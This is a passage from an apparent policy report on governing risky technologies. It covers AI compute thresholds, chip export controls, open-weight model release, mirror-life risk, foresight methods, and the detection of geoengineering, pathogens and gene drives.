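In an older projection, CNAS, a Washington think tank, similarly expected the cost of training a model to a given level of capability to fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, through better methods and better chips.

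Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable in the world at the time of their release. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 could therefore miss highly capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently.

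Public estimates of Anthropic's computing had typically been too high. Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for commercial reasons, so a regulator that relied on outside estimates might have put many models on the wrong side of a computing threshold. For now, such thresholds work largely because developers report honestly.

Lowering the threshold creates a different problem by bringing more models under regulation. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. No fixed threshold can suit both changes in the technology. Regulators have reason to lower it because better methods mean weaker hardware can now produce a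 dangerous model, but they also have reason to raise it because growing computing budgets make a model that was exceptional in 2023 ordinary by 2028.

A low computing threshold with light duties, followed by tests of what each model can do, seems the best compromise. A developer just above the threshold might only have to notify the regulator and run a standard set of tests, with heavier duties for models that did worryingly well. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever tests show that a model has reached a given level of ability with less computing than before. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new act of parliament.

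Another possibility is to measure a model's loss, which shows how well it predicts text after its first stage of training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use loss to set shared limits on their progress. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within such a limit while its models became much more capable.

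The new figures also affect plans for an international AI agency or any other agreement that would rely on watching large data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called them "really bad news" for such plans, because smaller, unwatched groups of chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models and that the strongest probably used more. He guessed that one of the strongest had needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that better methods had since cut this to 10^26, which is still a large and visible project. Both could be right at different times, because the sixfold trend would bring 10^26 down to DeepSeek's scale within two years. Watching data centres may therefore delay the spread of a capability without preventing it.

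### Controls on advanced chips

A government can also restrict access to AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. The rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. They have had an effect because a few companies dominate the industry. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. The Netherlands and Japan introduced related controls in 2023.

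Chip sales are easier to control than DNA sales in several ways. Few companies can make chips and a new factory takes years to build, so a buyer refused by one seller has few laxer ones to turn to. A large AI training run also needs thousands of chips. But chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. A company can also rent chips in another country instead of buying them.

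Even perfect enforcement would leave much of the world's AI computing outside the few companies that regulators watch most closely. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories together probably hold less than half of the total, though most of the rest presumably does ordinary work.

Researchers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would stop after a set number of operations, chips that would need a regularly renewed licence, and a worldwide register of who owns them. They accept that several of these ideas are not ready. Such controls would also not affect chips already sold, and buyers would distrust hardware that a foreign government could switch off.

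Export controls serve national strategy as well as safety. The American rules were meant partly to slow China's military and its AI industry, and successive administrations have tightened and relaxed them as relations and trade talks changed. This makes them a weaker model for governing unilateral deployment, because they restrict rivals but not the United States, which is one of the countries most able to deploy an AI system alone.

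### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

An open-weight model is harder to recall than a faulty car. Car makers know who bought the car, the owner wants it repaired, and there is only one of it. People download a model without giving their names, many are happy with it as it is, and each can make perfect copies for others. The model runs on the user's own computer, so the developer cannot shut it off remotely. Users also alter their copies and publish the results under new names, which makes them hard to find.

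On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose parameters it would share only with approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum as a file that users could pass directly to one another. Meta sent legal notices to have some copies and links removed, but it could not reach people who had already downloaded the file. Later that year, it published the next version openly.

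A licence that forbids harmful uses will influence a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but a criminal can ignore it. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That could end a model's use within hours if it runs on the developer's servers, but thousands of copies of an open-weight model would keep running even if the developer complied fully.

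So the rules for open models have to apply before release. The AI Act exempts many open models from some of its paperwork, but not those above the systemic-risk threshold. Their developers must assess the dangers, though they may still publish. A developer that first offers the model through its own servers can spend several months watching how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish it.

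A law that requires developers to assess a model before publishing it will not help if an employee steals it, so security rules matter even for companies that never intend to publish their models.

### What these controls cost

Most people who order DNA, buy chips or download models intend no harm, yet they bear most of the burden of these controls. For DNA screening that burden is modest. Software does most of the screening, and the main burdens are delays when an order is flagged and extra paperwork for universities. 王 reported that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expects the new American policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, and that Drew Endy of Stanford University was unsure whether the standards institute would get the money to do its part. If the institute verified suppliers too slowly, laboratories might be unable to buy what they need on time. Monrad and colleagues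 include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their conditions for success. This is sensible, because researchers who found screening intolerable would press for its repeal.

Customer checks can be unfair in a less visible way. A famous university passes them easily, but a new company may struggle to prove that it is genuine. So may laboratories in poor countries, some of which work on the diseases that kill the most people.

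Export controls are more expensive, and their costs grow as customers find alternatives. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as weapons under its export rules, after worries that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer responded by offering satellites without American parts, so that buyers could launch them from China. American companies lost business, though it is disputed how much of the loss the rules caused. Congress allowed the controls to be loosened from 2013. Chip controls give China a similar reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, the United States will lose both sales and the ability to restrict China's supply.

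Restrictions on publishing software have the worst record. In 1991, when American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Similar encryption now protects ordinary banking and shopping, so a successful ban might have caused more harm than the criminals it was meant to hinder.

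Open-weight models have comparable benefits. Independent researchers use them to study how AI systems fail, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company, and countries with no leading developer can adapt them to their own languages. A ban on all open models would sacrifice these benefits to stop a small number of dangerous releases. Requiring tests only for the first models to reach a new level of ability would sacrifice much less, because most developers publish models that add little to what people can already download.

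## Spotting a dangerous technology before it is used

A DNA supplier can stop a dangerous order only if somebody has already worked out which sequences are dangerous. Most other controls have the same limit, because a regulator has to know what to look for. Anticipatory governance means looking for the risks of a technology, and preparing rules for it, before it is in use. It is an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what a technology does only once it has become hard to control. The full process has five steps:

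1. Scan research and industry for signs of a new capability.
2. Judge how plausible it is and how much harm it could do.
3. Rehearse the decisions it would force on governments.
4. Agree on a trigger, meaning an observable event that will start a particular response.
5. Hand the result to someone with the power to act.

### Scanning for signals

In a typical horizon scan, the organisers ask experts to name developments that could matter but that few people are watching. The experts score the suggestions privately, discuss them, and score them again. Private scoring makes it harder for one prominent expert to sway the group.

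The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists and looked up to five years ahead. The board describes the exercise as "not predictive", and its main messages are broad. One is that capabilities are outpacing the rules for them. Such messages may help a government set priorities, but they are too general for a regulator to use in deciding which laboratory to visit.

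There is a little evidence on how well scans predict. The conservation scientist William Sutherland and colleagues published a list of 15 emerging issues for 2010 and reviewed it about ten years later. Microplastic pollution, which few people outside marine science had discussed in 2010, had become a worldwide concern, while some of the other issues had developed much less. This is encouraging, but the team was reviewing its own list, and such a review cannot show how many important issues the experts failed to include.

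Research registers record actual projects, so they depend less on opinion. But people can register late or not at all. He Jiankui entered his trial in the Chinese register only in November 2018, after the gene-edited twins had been born. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials not registered in advance. The same rule could work for gene drives or outdoor aerosol tests, but only with researchers who want to publish.

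A standing panel can keep watching a subject after press coverage fades. The UN Scientific Advisory Board published eleven briefs between January 2025 and March 2026, on subjects from deep-sea mining to deception by AI systems. A panel that covers so many subjects will often repeat other people's warnings. The board's brief on mirror life, for example, appeared about fifteen months after scientists warned about it in *Science*.

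### Judging plausibility and harm

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a risk, and others can score those estimates afterwards. A common score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster with the lowest average score ranks best.

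In tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found people who were consistently good at forecasting. Most of the questions were settled within about a year. Nobody has a comparable record on catastrophes decades away, because hardly any questions about them have been settled. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance, and the median forecaster with an excellent record gave it 1 per cent. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

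A government may not need to know which group is right. Let B be the benefit lost by giving up a technology, H the harm if it goes wrong, and p the chance that it does. Giving it up is worthwhile if pH is greater than B, or in other words if

p > B/H.

If the harm would be 10,000 times as large as the benefit, a ban makes sense at any probability above 1 in 10,000, so two people who put the probability at 1 per cent and 6 per cent should both support it. But this reasoning can justify banning almost anything if the story is frightening enough. Anyone who proposes a ban should therefore be able to explain step by step how the harm would come about, and should count the people who would suffer from losing the technology.

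### Rehearsing decisions about climate cooling

The Centre for Future Generations has led a large rehearsal of decisions on stratospheric aerosol injection, with partners including the Australian National University and the University of Leeds. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, funded the work. The agency is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling and funds both scientific studies and governance work. *Strategic foresight on climate-changed futures* (Lavery and Scharf, 2025) sets out the plan to write scenarios and then use them to look for forms of governance that would be effective and that people would accept.

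The researchers developed the scenarios in two ways. They interviewed more than 100 people and held workshops for a further 130, and from these they assembled possible futures by combining different answers to the main uncertainties. Separately, 22 experts used software to work out which factors influence which others. The Centre for Future Generations published the result in October 2026 as four scenarios set in 2036, all of which assume that emissions stay close to their present course. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes them briefly:

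- An international agreement on restraint comes under pressure.
- A company prepares a large outdoor test.
- Misinformation threatens to destabilise a research programme in the Arctic.
- One country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify whether it is true.

All of these scenarios are plausible. Stardust has already released test particles without telling the public, and the unresolved accusations about biological weapons in Ukraine show how the last scenario might go.

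The Centre suggests three ways to use the scenarios in a workshop. In a "futures wheel", participants start with an event and trace its consequences, then the consequences of those. In backcasting, they start with a desired outcome and work back to the steps that would lead there. In robustness testing, they test one proposed rule in all four futures. For instance, a ban on deployment might look sound in the first future, but in the fourth it would achieve little without independent monitoring.

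The Centre concludes that such monitoring is useful whatever a country thinks of solar geoengineering, and that states without their own experts may negotiate from a weaker position. It also found that climate officials and security officials are discussing the subject separately. The 22 experts found no defensible deployment plausible unless governments also cut emissions faster.

The other part of the project was three two-day crisis simulations led by Danielle Young at Leeds. The 35 participants were academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners from several countries. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines.

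None of the three simulations produced an agreement on how to govern aerosol injection. Sovereignty and strategic competition, rather than concern for the climate, drove the talks. People playing governments exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect domestic experiments. They often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on, and let false claims go unchallenged when doing so helped block a consensus. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves were at a disadvantage throughout.

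All three simulated talks failed, and the design made some of this likely. The organisers had deliberately reproduced today's international tensions, and *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026) describes the method as open-ended exercises about decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". Before the simulations, Young (2024) had argued in *Who Can Govern from a House on Fire?* that governing solar geoengineering depends on an international order now under severe strain. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often real talks would fail.

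Still, real governments have behaved in much the same way. At the UN Environment Assembly, they twice failed to agree even to commission a study. There is also some evidence that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. In experiments by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, students who played the parties in real disputes reached the actual outcome about 60 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as people who only read about the dispute and guessed. But the students chose from a short list of possible outcomes, which is much easier than predicting how talks about an unused technology will go.

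The simulations are most useful for the tactics they revealed. A diplomat who has watched someone use the word "research" to protect a national programme will want that word defined before negotiations begin. ARIA suggests starting with shared research principles, better monitoring and investment in countries' scientific expertise, all of which governments could accept even if they disagree about deployment.

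### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have every such molecule reversed. Existing life could not evolve into one, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might one day build one.

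In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists from ten countries published a warning about this. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain how a mirror bacterium might cause a disaster:

1. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally kills them.
2. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to reversed ones. In experiments, mirror proteins do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.
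3. The bacteria could then multiply inside people, animals and plants.
4. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them.
5. They would not starve, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but that dependence might be lost through mutation, or another scientist could remove it deliberately. Adamala and colleagues think drugs and resistant crops would protect only some people and places, since nobody could treat every ecosystem. They conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary.

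Scientists wrote in *Science* as early as 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*. Even so, in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives $3 million), and Chinese and European agencies funded related projects. Most scientists who had thought about the matter expected mirror life to interact so little with ordinary life that it would be harmless, according to a forum post, *Biological risk from the mirror world*.

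Somebody had spotted a possible danger from mirror life in 1992, but nobody thoroughly assessed the harm for about three decades. According to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, someone at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, eventually suggested looking into it, and in 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt at MIT to study this and other biological risks. Esvelt became alarmed, but he was not an expert in all the fields involved, so in February 2022 he explained his reasoning to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman was troubled too, and both later signed the warning. A horizon scan that collected current opinions would probably have missed the danger, because finding it took someone with the money and time to check an assumption that most specialists shared.

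### How strong the case is

Germany's biosafety committee independently examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The World Health Organization similarly says in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that creating mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and appears to offer few benefits.

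Some biologists disagree. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus), the biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He says several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be much less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, argues in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* (Scientific American) that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and not survive well.

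The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop where participants held a range of views, and one noted that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking. Researchers can collect some of that evidence safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making a mirror organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, which counts against Perrin on that point, but the evidence on immunity is less certain.

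A ban on mirror bacteria would make sense even if the critics are mostly right. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without living cells, so a ban would sacrifice little, and even a low probability of disaster is enough to justify it. The disagreement matters much more for related research, where a ban would deprive medicine of some benefits.

### Choosing a trigger

Adamala and colleagues want restrictions to begin well before anyone can make a living mirror cell. They recommend that nobody make a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They want no new limits on ordinary work with mirror molecules, some of which may become long-lasting drugs.

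The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the structure in a cell that assembles proteins, and is made of more than 50 proteins folded together with RNA. A working mirror version would make mirror proteins easier to produce, which is why some scientists want one and others fear it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody made one but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Ellington, who had doubted both the danger and the need to raise an alarm so early, told the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another participant thought it was too early to choose any measures.

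Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning, says the line where research must stop should not be "just before the final bad outcome", because then crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. He is right about mirror bacteria, which would be very hard to eliminate once released. But an earlier line always stops more harmless work, so fewer scientists will accept it.

A trigger also requires someone to watch for the event and a response agreed in advance. As of early 2026, mirror life had neither. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Ireland that many people feel it is too early to act but have not said what signs would change their minds, or whose job it is to look for them. The same questions apply to solar geoengineering, for which Peterson and Nicholson (2025) have proposed a "readiness framework" in *SRM Governance Horizons*.

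There is still time to respond to the threat of mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts its possible creation 10 to 30 years away, and a UK government note doubts whether it is possible at all. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect it. But advances in building ordinary cells from scratch will bring mirror life closer even if nobody works on it directly.

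### Getting someone to act

Scientists often cite the Asilomar conference of 1975 as the model for restraint. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he held off. In July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked biologists to postpone some such experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

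The meeting had lasting effects because a public agency took up its advice. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research, and in 1976 it issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the conference also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and their leaders mostly knew one another. However, the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was starting to use the same techniques in its secret weapons programme.

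Later Asilomar meetings had no such funder behind them. In 2010 experts met there to discuss rules for geoengineering research. In 2017 AI researchers and company leaders agreed on 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Nobody could withhold money from a company that ignored this principle, and the companies have raced each other to develop AI since then.

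Mirror life is closer to the 1975 case, because the work is expensive and depends largely on public and charitable money. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria do not believe anyone is now trying to create them, and some had previously hoped to do so themselves. Several American funders have said they will not pay for the work. In February 2025, at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar, participants signed an appeal that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium.

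This is a good result for a warning less than two years old, but nearly all of it is voluntary. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. By February 2026 no major scientific body had declared a moratorium. This disappointed Fady, who regards a promise not to try to create mirror life as the least controversial step available. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief calls for red lines and a dedicated global forum, but the board can only advise.

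Governments also fail to act on foresight work they have paid for. In October 2016 Britain rehearsed its response to a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. By June 2020, well into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons, and no minister had to answer for the other 14. A simple remedy would be to make one named person responsible for each lesson and require that person to report publicly by a fixed date on what has been done, or why nothing will be.

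### False alarms, publicity and interested experts

The opinion post *Mirror Life* argues that scientists have repeatedly called for bans, and that the benefits came but the disasters did not. Genetic engineering fits this description. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines within a few years as experiments continued without harm. But some warnings have been correct, such as the one the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland gave in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed it at the time.

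False alarms are unavoidable when real dangers are rare. Suppose that 2 of 100 emerging technologies are dangerous, and that a panel flags both of them along with a tenth of the harmless ones. About 10 of its 12 alarms will be false. The first response to an alarm should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to undo, like the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, which delayed some experiments by less than a year. An indefinite ban should require stronger evidence, unless few people would miss the technology.

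Malicious people can also learn from a warning what to try. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a deputy to Osama bin Laden, wrote in a memo that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. The geneticist George Church, who signed the warning about mirror life, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could start from what scientists have already published, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

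Two of the scientists behind the warning reply in Think Global Health that building a mirror organism would still take enormous resources and expertise, so governments have time to keep it out of reach. They find it hard to imagine a state wanting a weapon that would spare nobody, but they take seriously the possibility that an extremist group would. They were probably right to speak early, because ordinary research was already heading towards mirror life and researchers could not have changed course without knowing why. The argument for an early public warning would be much weaker if one person could create the danger next month. It would then be safer to tell only the people who can fix the problem, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings.

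The people who understand a new technology well enough to assess it usually have a stake in it. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, which the warning would leave unrestricted. ARIA funds both research on climate cooling and exercises that concluded that the world needs more independent research. The head of the organisation behind the 2010 Asilomar geoengineering meeting had previously worked for a company that hoped to sell carbon credits from ocean fertilisation.

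None of this makes their conclusions wrong, and few people with no stake in mirror biology would understand it well enough to serve on a review panel. Experts deserve most trust when they argue against their own interests. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had both hoped to help create mirror life, but they signed the warning against creating it. It would also help to pay some sceptics, such as Perrin, to look for mistakes in the analysis, since people who were already worried have done most of the organised work on mirror life so far.

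## Detecting a deployment and responding to it

Governments will fail to foresee some technologies, and some actors will ignore the rules. Governments then have to detect a release after it has begun, identify it, find out who is responsible and decide how to respond. They managed all of this with CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas whose production the Montreal Protocol had banned by 2010. In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012. Campaigners found Chinese factories using it to make insulating foam, and in 2019 scientists used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply.

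Scientists had measured CFC-11 routinely for decades, but they still took about seven years after the extra emissions began to identify the source region. The Chinese government also had no strategic reason to protect the factories. A government that was cooling the planet on purpose would be much less willing to stop.

### Finding particles in the stratosphere

Some satellite instruments measure how much a layer of particles dims the Sun as it rises or sets behind the edge of the Earth. Others fire laser pulses downwards and time the reflections. Ultraviolet and infrared sensors can detect sulphur dioxide gas in the weeks before it turns into particles.

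*Satellite and Model Data to Inform Solar Radiation Modification Techniques* (Li and Boucher, 2026), a report to the European Space Agency, concludes that existing systems would almost certainly detect a large deployment but could miss a small test or the early stages of a programme that grew gradually. Natural variation in the amount of material in the stratosphere hides weak signals, and no current system monitors particles at every height worldwide.

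| Release | Sulphur dioxide | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One of Make Sunsets' largest balloons | Less than 2 kilograms | Practically none |
| A small test | A few tonnes | Poor today; good with a proposed European sensor |
| First year of Smith and Wagner's programme | About 200,000 tonnes | The flights would probably give it away first |
| Raikoke volcano, 2019 | About 1.5 million tonnes | Satellites tracked it |
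| Mount Pinatubo, 1991 | About 20 million tonnes | Satellites tracked it |

The proposed sensor, CAIRT, would look sideways through the atmosphere. Li and Boucher's project simulated what it would detect during the first injections of a cooling programme. On one simulated orbit, it measured 3.4 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in one plume as 3.1 tonnes, and 0.5 tonnes in another as 0.4 tonnes. CAIRT could have located such a release within days, but the European Space Agency did not select it for funding. Italy's space agency and NASA are designing a laser instrument that may launch in 2035.

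Balloons can find thinner layers of particles than satellites. According to a *New York Times* article reproduced in NOAA's *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024), the American agency sends a lunchbox-sized instrument up to about 27 kilometres, where it draws in air and measures the particles with a laser. The programme costs less than $1 million a year. NOAA first needs to learn what particle levels are normal, which it expects to take three to five years of regular launches from seven sites.

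This coverage has large gaps. NOAA launches balloons every three weeks from Colorado, but only four times a year from Hawaii, Réunion and New Zealand. According to NOAA, most satellite instruments detect only particles wider than 0.2 micrometres, and balloon instruments only those wider than 0.15. Newly formed droplets could therefore go undetected until they grew.

If a balloon found something odd, scientists could attach a very sensitive sulphur dioxide detector to one of NASA's high-altitude aircraft. NOAA's team thought they could have it in the air within three weeks, and that the flying time would cost $1 million to $1.5 million. A sample would help identify the material. Coated silica spheres could only have come from a factory, whereas volcanic plumes often contain ash and follow an eruption that other instruments record.

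Researchers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have written an algorithm that estimates from a plume how much material someone released, where and when. They tested it on the eruption of Pinatubo, which emitted about a hundred times as much sulphur dioxide as the first year of Smith and Wagner's programme would, so it may be much less accurate for a weak, continuous release.

In 2024 the American system was still years from being ready. Li and Boucher expect the first clue to come from intelligence, such as reports of unusual aircraft movements, which scientists would use to decide where to point their instruments. Smith and Wagner also point to aircraft, concluding that a full programme would need too many flights for anybody to hide. European governments rely partly on American satellites, and also worry that the United States might cut those programmes or restrict access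 to the data.

### Particles that identify their maker

Winds mix plumes from different places within weeks, so if two countries were both releasing sulphur, a sample would not show whose it was. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (*From Particles to Policy*, 2026) propose solving this with manufactured particles that carry a built-in label. They have a commercial interest, since three of the four work at Stardust Labs, part of the company that hopes to sell such particles, and the fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, consults for it.

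Each batch would contain small amounts of several trace elements or isotopes (versions of an element with different masses) in its own combination. With 20 markers, each at one of ten levels, there would be 10^20 possible codes. If ten million batches received codes at random, the chance that any two matched would be about

(10^7)² / (2 × 10^20),

or one in two million. A public register would list the codes. A second signature, known only to the coordinating authority and approved laboratories, would show which factory had made the particles and expose anyone who had copied a public code.

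Labelling the particles would work best among countries that were already cooperating, because inspectors could tell which member of a joint programme had released more than its share. A lone deployer could use sulphur, which carries no label and costs less. Inspectors would know the material came from outside the programme, but Yahav and colleagues accept that tracing a small covert release to its source would still take forensic or intelligence work. Researchers also still have to show that the labels survive in the stratosphere and that aircraft can collect enough particles to read them.

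The authors' interest matters because their argument favours solid particles over sulphates, and a rule that required labels would exclude Stardust's cheapest competitor. In December 2026 the same four people made a similar case to lawyers and security officials in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026). They are right that governments need independent measurements, and much of what they recommend does not depend on their product. For example, a satellite system that measures particle layers from the dimming of the Sun would also work for sulphates, and they estimate it would cost $150 million to $300 million.

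### Connecting the particles to a drought

Suppose a country has a severe drought in one year out of ten on average, and another country's aerosols raise the chance to 15 per cent a year. Over twenty years the first country should expect three droughts instead of two, a difference that luck alone often produces. To separate the aerosols' effect from luck, scientists would have to run climate models with and without the aerosols. If the models were accurate, the aerosols would account for a third of the risk (1 − 10/15), so any particular drought would probably have happened anyway.

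Climate models may not be accurate. Lazard notes that for some regions, some models project more rainfall and others project less. Better models could reduce these differences, but the climate would still vary chaotically.

Worldwide patterns are easier to recognise than a change in one place. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a program on simulations of five ways to inject aerosols, all aiming for the same global temperature. With temperature, rainfall and sea-ice data from around the world, the program could tell the five apart about 8 to 14 years after the start. At its best it was right 87 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. With a single measure from a single region, it was never right more than 60 per cent of the time, so a country with only its own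 rainfall data would probably find it harder to identify the method used.

A lone deployer might be easier to recognise. Earlier research that Petchetti and Visioni describe distinguished seven uncoordinated releases, each at a different latitude, within about two years. But knowing the latitude of a release would not by itself identify the country responsible, and both studies used simulated climates. Observers of the real climate would have only one history to study and could not be sure the model was right, so they would probably need longer.

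Yahav and colleagues would avoid the question of whether the cooling caused a drought. Under their scheme, countries would agree on an amount of cooling, instruments would show whether anyone had exceeded it, and a complaint about drought would fail if nobody had. This would discourage invented accusations. But a country would have no remedy under the agreement if an approved programme did cause its drought, and a lone deployer would not have agreed to a limit.

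### Pathogens and gene drives

Doctors usually notice a new pathogen because people fall ill in an unusual way. Tests of sewage or air travellers can sometimes find it earlier. Testing for a known pathogen is cheap, but finding an unknown one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and looking for something that should not be there.

Surveillance also depends on governments reporting honestly, but other governments sometimes punish those that do. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that expects the same treatment has a reason to report late.

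For gene drives, inspectors would trap insects and test their DNA. Many designs include a bacterial gene called Cas9, which wild mosquitoes do not have, so the test itself is simple. The difficulty is catching enough mosquitoes. If a fraction f of them carry the drive, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one carrier is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one carrier of a gene drive, monitors would need to test about 300 randomly sampled mosquitoes if 1 per cent carry the drive, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent do. An efficient drive can nearly double its share each generation while it is rare, so carriers could go from 1 per cent to more than half of a local population in six or seven generations, or several months. Quarterly trapping might therefore not find the drive until it was common.

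Investigators compare an organism's genome with samples from laboratories and from nature to identify its source. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Genetic evidence helped lead the FBI to a flask at an army laboratory, but the FBI did not name a suspect until 2008. The suspect, the microbiologist Bruce Ivins, had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. An expert panel later found that the science alone could not prove the spores had come from that flask.

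Engineered DNA contains more clues to its origin, because laboratories tend to reuse the same parts and methods. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a computer model on DNA designs from about 1,300 laboratories, and it identified the right one about 70 per cent of the time. Those laboratories had shared their designs openly and were not trying to hide, whereas a careful attacker could copy another group's habits. Scientists have sequenced millions of samples of the Covid-19 virus and still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. A government that retaliated on genetic evidence alone could easily punish the wrong country.

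### What outsiders can observe of AI

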